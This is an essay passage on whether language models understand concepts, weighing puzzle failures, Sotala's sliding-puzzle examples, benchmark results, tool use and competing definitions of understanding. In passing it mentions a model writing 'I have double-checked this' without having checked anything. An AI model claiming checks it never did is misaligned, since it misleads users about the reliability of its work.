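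In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion, noting that models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. This is probably their best evidence of a missing ability, because the puzzle is solvable and the answer is short. But they suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, and say that one can't judge how hard a problem is for a model without knowing the model's training data.

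The researchers also did not test people. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* reports the objection that people, too, get long puzzles wrong without pen and paper.

Blaming every failure on performance would make competence impossible to disprove. To support such an explanation, researchers need to remove the suspected obstacle without helping the model with the concept, and then see whether it succeeds. Asking for a few moves at a time was a good test of this kind, and the model still failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

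### If the next model passes

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, argues that language models with such impressive abilities should have managed certain simple tasks without special training. Sotala concludes from their failures that their training generalises poorly, and that they will also fail at the new problems a generally intelligent system has to solve. Sotala doesn't claim that any particular task is beyond language models.

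One of the tasks was a sliding puzzle. A piece can move into an empty square above, below or beside it, and the solver has to find the smallest number of moves:

```
Start                     Target
Sun    Leaf    -          Snake   Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star       -       Sun    -
-      Flower  -          Leaf    -      Bell
```

According to its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its solution several times, but the solution contained an impossible move and pieces vanished from its diagrams. Four other models moved pieces diagonally. GPT-4.5 gave 30 as the minimum.

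The minimum is 15 moves. The Sun has to travel at least two squares, the Leaf three, the Bell three, the Snake two, the Star two and the Flower three, and a solution of that total length exists. A legal solution can't have 30 moves, because every move changes the total distance left by exactly one, so getting from 15 to 0 takes an odd number of moves.

Claude did much better when Sotala first asked the more general question of how to solve this type of puzzle. It named a suitable search method and, given the same puzzle again, wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Claude had already been able to identify the method but hadn't used it until the general question brought it up.

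Other failures came from everyday use. Several models kept asking two or three questions at a time after being told to ask only one. In a story Claude wrote, a character had left a jacket in a closet with an object in the jacket's pocket, but Claude later described her touching the object in her own pocket.

Sotala expected AI companies to fix such examples once they read about them, and wrote that later success on the same examples would be "zero evidence" that models were approaching general intelligence. Much of this is reasonable, although it can look like a refusal to let any result count. A result supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a model that generalises well would pass the published examples 95% of the time, and a model trained on those examples would pass 90% of the time. A pass is then only 1.06 times as likely from the first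 model as from the second, so it gives little indication of which kind of model is being tested.

The original failures could still be informative, because the models had presumably not trained on those particular examples. Success on new examples would be informative too. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that generalises well passes new examples 95% of the time and one that doesn't passes 30% of the time. A pass would then favour the view that the model generalises well by more than three to one. The "zero evidence" claim is therefore nearly right for the published examples, but not for the whole class of tasks.

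The view would become untestable if its supporters put every success down to training and treated every new failure as confirmation. With so many people using these systems, somebody will always find another failure. Sotala partly avoids this by saying the conclusion would change if larger models went back to getting better at generalising at the earlier pace. In the original essay, Sotala gave a probability of about 70% that reasoning models wouldn't alter the overall picture. After readers replied, Sotala cut this to 30% at most, having thought of general habits that might prevent many of the errors, such as checking that a story doesn't contradict itself.

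The essay also predicted that models would keep improving at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results". If the claim about novel results covers mathematics, the proofs of 2026 refuted it within about 18 months, but it is much harder to judge if it covers only fields without automatic checks.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest, but some readers have tried the puzzles themselves. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro described a similar search but answered 23 without running it. In August 2025, one reader found that GPT-5 still lost at noughts and crosses by failing to block a threat, but blocked it and won when it reasoned for longer. Each of these results comes from one person's trial. A proper retest would generate new sliding puzzles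 at random, give each model many attempts at each one, and report how the success rate changed across model generations.

One reader also warned that people have often claimed language models could never do a particular thing, and then the next models did it. Sotala replied that the opposite prediction has failed just as regularly. With each new model, somebody announces that it finally reasons properly, and then people find the same kinds of mistake.

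### Templates, training data and alien minds

To explain the failures, Sotala quotes Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI. Ruthenis argued that a language model searches its memory for the "closest-match template problem", adapts it a little and gives the solution to that, whereas people build a detailed model of the actual problem and correct it until it fits. With enough templates, both methods would give the same answers, but Ruthenis thought this would take so many that progress might stall at around the level of GPT-4.

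Progress didn't stall there, though the idea of templates fits some errors very well. In the altered riddles, nearly all of the models' mistakes were answers to a riddle with a trick in it, as one would expect if they had retrieved the original. The idea fits the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis badly, because nobody had solved that problem or a close copy of it. It could cover this case if templates included more abstract things, such as standard methods of proof, but then it would no longer distinguish models from people, because mathematicians use standard methods too.

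People also fall back on familiar patterns that don't fit. Sotala describes thinking, during a power cut, of playing a video game. Sotala knew the electricity was off, and noticed the mistake a moment later. So someone can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to apply it. The question is how often this happens and whether the person catches it.

In March 2026, Jeremy Howard claimed that models do well only inside their training distribution. His claim is about where models fail rather than how they work, and one objection is that "outside the distribution" may just be a name for failure. To make the contrast with people more concrete, one participant in the debate argued that humanity invented language, mathematics and industry over thousands of years without new training data from outside, and that it is hard to see this as filling gaps between things people already knew.

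Another participant replied that people also move beyond what they know slowly. A researcher takes a small step, learns from the result and builds on it the next day, often for months. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can keep notes, but it can't learn in this lasting way. If that is the limitation, Howard could be right that models struggle with new problems, even if they understand the concepts involved.

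Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks we lack adequate ways to measure AI's intelligence. She sees AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and proposes adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals (Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, 2026).

Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to small, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number. He failed when nobody present knew the answer. Removing the familiar names from a program is a similar control, because it takes away a cue that could produce the right answer without any reasoning.

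If models really are alien, a right definition is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a person, as Mancoridis and colleagues stress, but a wrong answer is also weaker evidence of confusion. An adult who couldn't count the Ds in DEEPSEEK would have a serious problem with counting or reading, whereas a model may fail because it receives the word in chunks rather than as single letters. The argument's premise that understanding guarantees right answers comes from experience with people, and we can't assume it holds for a system that fails for different reasons.

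### The case that models do understand

Some of the strongest evidence that models do understand concepts comes from research mathematics. It includes the proofs of autumn 2026 and a report from Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science. Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem on which he had spent several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is difficult to explain how a system could do this without grasping the concepts in the problem, at least in the sense of being able to use them.

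The same model still makes elementary mistakes. Fu's *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* describes recurring errors that a good high-school student would have spotted immediately. This is one user's report on about a week's work, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But any account of the model's understanding has to allow for both these errors and its evident ability to solve a problem that Knuth was stuck on.

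There is also evidence from inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models trained only on text arranged colour words in a way that matched how people perceive colours. The features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for "small" and "opposite" in several languages are stronger evidence, because changing them changed the model's answers. A concept that a network represents in this way is more than a memorised phrase. However, a representation may be active in only some tasks, so the model may not use it in a rare case.

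*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the chain of thought in a similar way. It argues that a system is reasoning if it imitates the steps by which a person thinks through a problem and this produces new information, whatever the underlying mechanism. The steps in "three brothers, six sisters, so each brother has seven sisters" lead to the same answer whether a person or a model writes them. The argument is most persuasive when the steps determine the answer. It is less persuasive when a model writes "I have double-checked this" without checking anything, because the model has imitated only the words.

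Many of the gaps have also closed within a generation or two of models. The best models now solve letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and coding agents can work in languages that earlier systems couldn't handle. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, points to SimpleBench, a set of short questions about everyday situations. The first models to reach roughly human level on it had done so by March 2026, while models a year and a half earlier scored half as well. Kirgis adds that developers can train models for such tests in ways that don't generalise.

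*BrainBench* (2026), another test of common sense, shows how uneven the progress is. These are the lowest and highest scores in four of its categories:

| Kind of question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on an unstated physical constraint | GPT-4o mini, 0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 73% |
| Tests something under the wrong conditions | GPT-4o, 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% |
| Contains a circular dependency | GPT-4o, 33% | Claude Sonnet, 100% |
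| Involves a negation or an exception | GPT-5.4 with thinking, 47% | GPT-4o mini, 73% |

Newer models led in most categories, but a small model from 2024 had the best score on negations and exceptions. A category's score may depend on only a few questions, so this result could be partly luck.

When newer models succeed where earlier ones failed, the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of language models. The premise that "language models get some of these cases wrong" should therefore specify which model was tested and when. Every model so far has made some mistakes, but the particular cases keep changing. Whether newer models understand more depends partly on how they improved. Training a model on thousands of sliding puzzles makes it better at sliding puzzles, but if its scores rise on tasks that nobody trained it for, it has probably become better at generalising.

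### Does it count if a program finds the answer?

Several of these successes came from models that wrote and ran code. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools from their experiments because they wanted to test reasoning rather than get correct answers. They compare a model with a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software can do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

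The comparison works better for some tools than for others. Suppose a model pastes `twice(twice)(twice)(add3)(0)` into Python and reports 48. Python applied the definition and the model only had to copy the line correctly, so the answer is no evidence that the model can apply `twice`. But if no existing software can read the notation, and the model writes a program that evaluates the expression, the model must have worked out the notation's rules. The agents that wrote their own Brainfuck generators were much closer to this second case.

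A program for the Tower of Hanoi is somewhere in between. It has to express a rule that works for any number of disks, unlike a list of moves for three disks. But the program is a standard textbook example, so the models that wrote it for Lawsen may have remembered it. A better test would change a rule, for instance by allowing disks to move only between neighbouring pegs. The shortest solution for n disks then has 3ⁿ − 1 moves, and the usual program gives illegal ones. If the model adapted its program correctly, that would be good evidence that it understood why the original worked.

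Success with tools also doesn't make up for failure without them. People who use pen and paper for long calculations aren't thought to understand less. But a model that can write the program and still makes an illegal move at step 40 has a weakness that matters whenever it works without the program. The two results measure different abilities, so a fair report would include both.

### What one wrong answer means under different definitions

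Much of the disagreement remains even when people accept the same facts. For example, a model might define `twice` correctly but give 24 for `twice(twice)(twice)(add3)(0)` when it has to answer at once. When it can write out each substitution, it might get the correct answer, 48, in 19 of 20 attempts.

One can define understanding by behaviour, as the ability to apply a concept correctly across a range of cases. Whether the model understands `twice` then depends on the test conditions. It fails if it must answer immediately, but nearly always passes if it has time to work through the steps. Allowing that time seems fairer, because most people who understand `twice` would also fail if they had only a second to answer. Under the all-or-nothing definition of Mancoridis and colleagues, however, the model's one wrong attempt in 20 would still mean that it doesn't understand.

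If understanding is defined by internal mechanism, a model understands a rule only if it uses the rule to reach its answer. Researchers could test this by finding the features that represent "apply two times" and replacing them with those for "apply three times". If the answer to `twice(add3)(10)` then changed from 16 to 19, the model would be using a representation of the rule. A model that understands `twice` in this sense might still say 24 because a tendency to double numbers overrode the rule. It might also have memorised the correct answer, 48, without understanding the rule. Nobody seems to have done this experiment, so the wrong answer doesn't show whether the model understands `twice` by this definition.

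Someone who relies on the model will care more about how often it is right. At 19 out of 20, it has about a 60% chance of solving ten such problems in a row, if its errors are independent. That accuracy is useful for a programmer who runs every suggestion before accepting it, but far too low for an automatic system with nothing to catch the mistakes. On this definition, whether the model understands `twice` well enough depends on the job.
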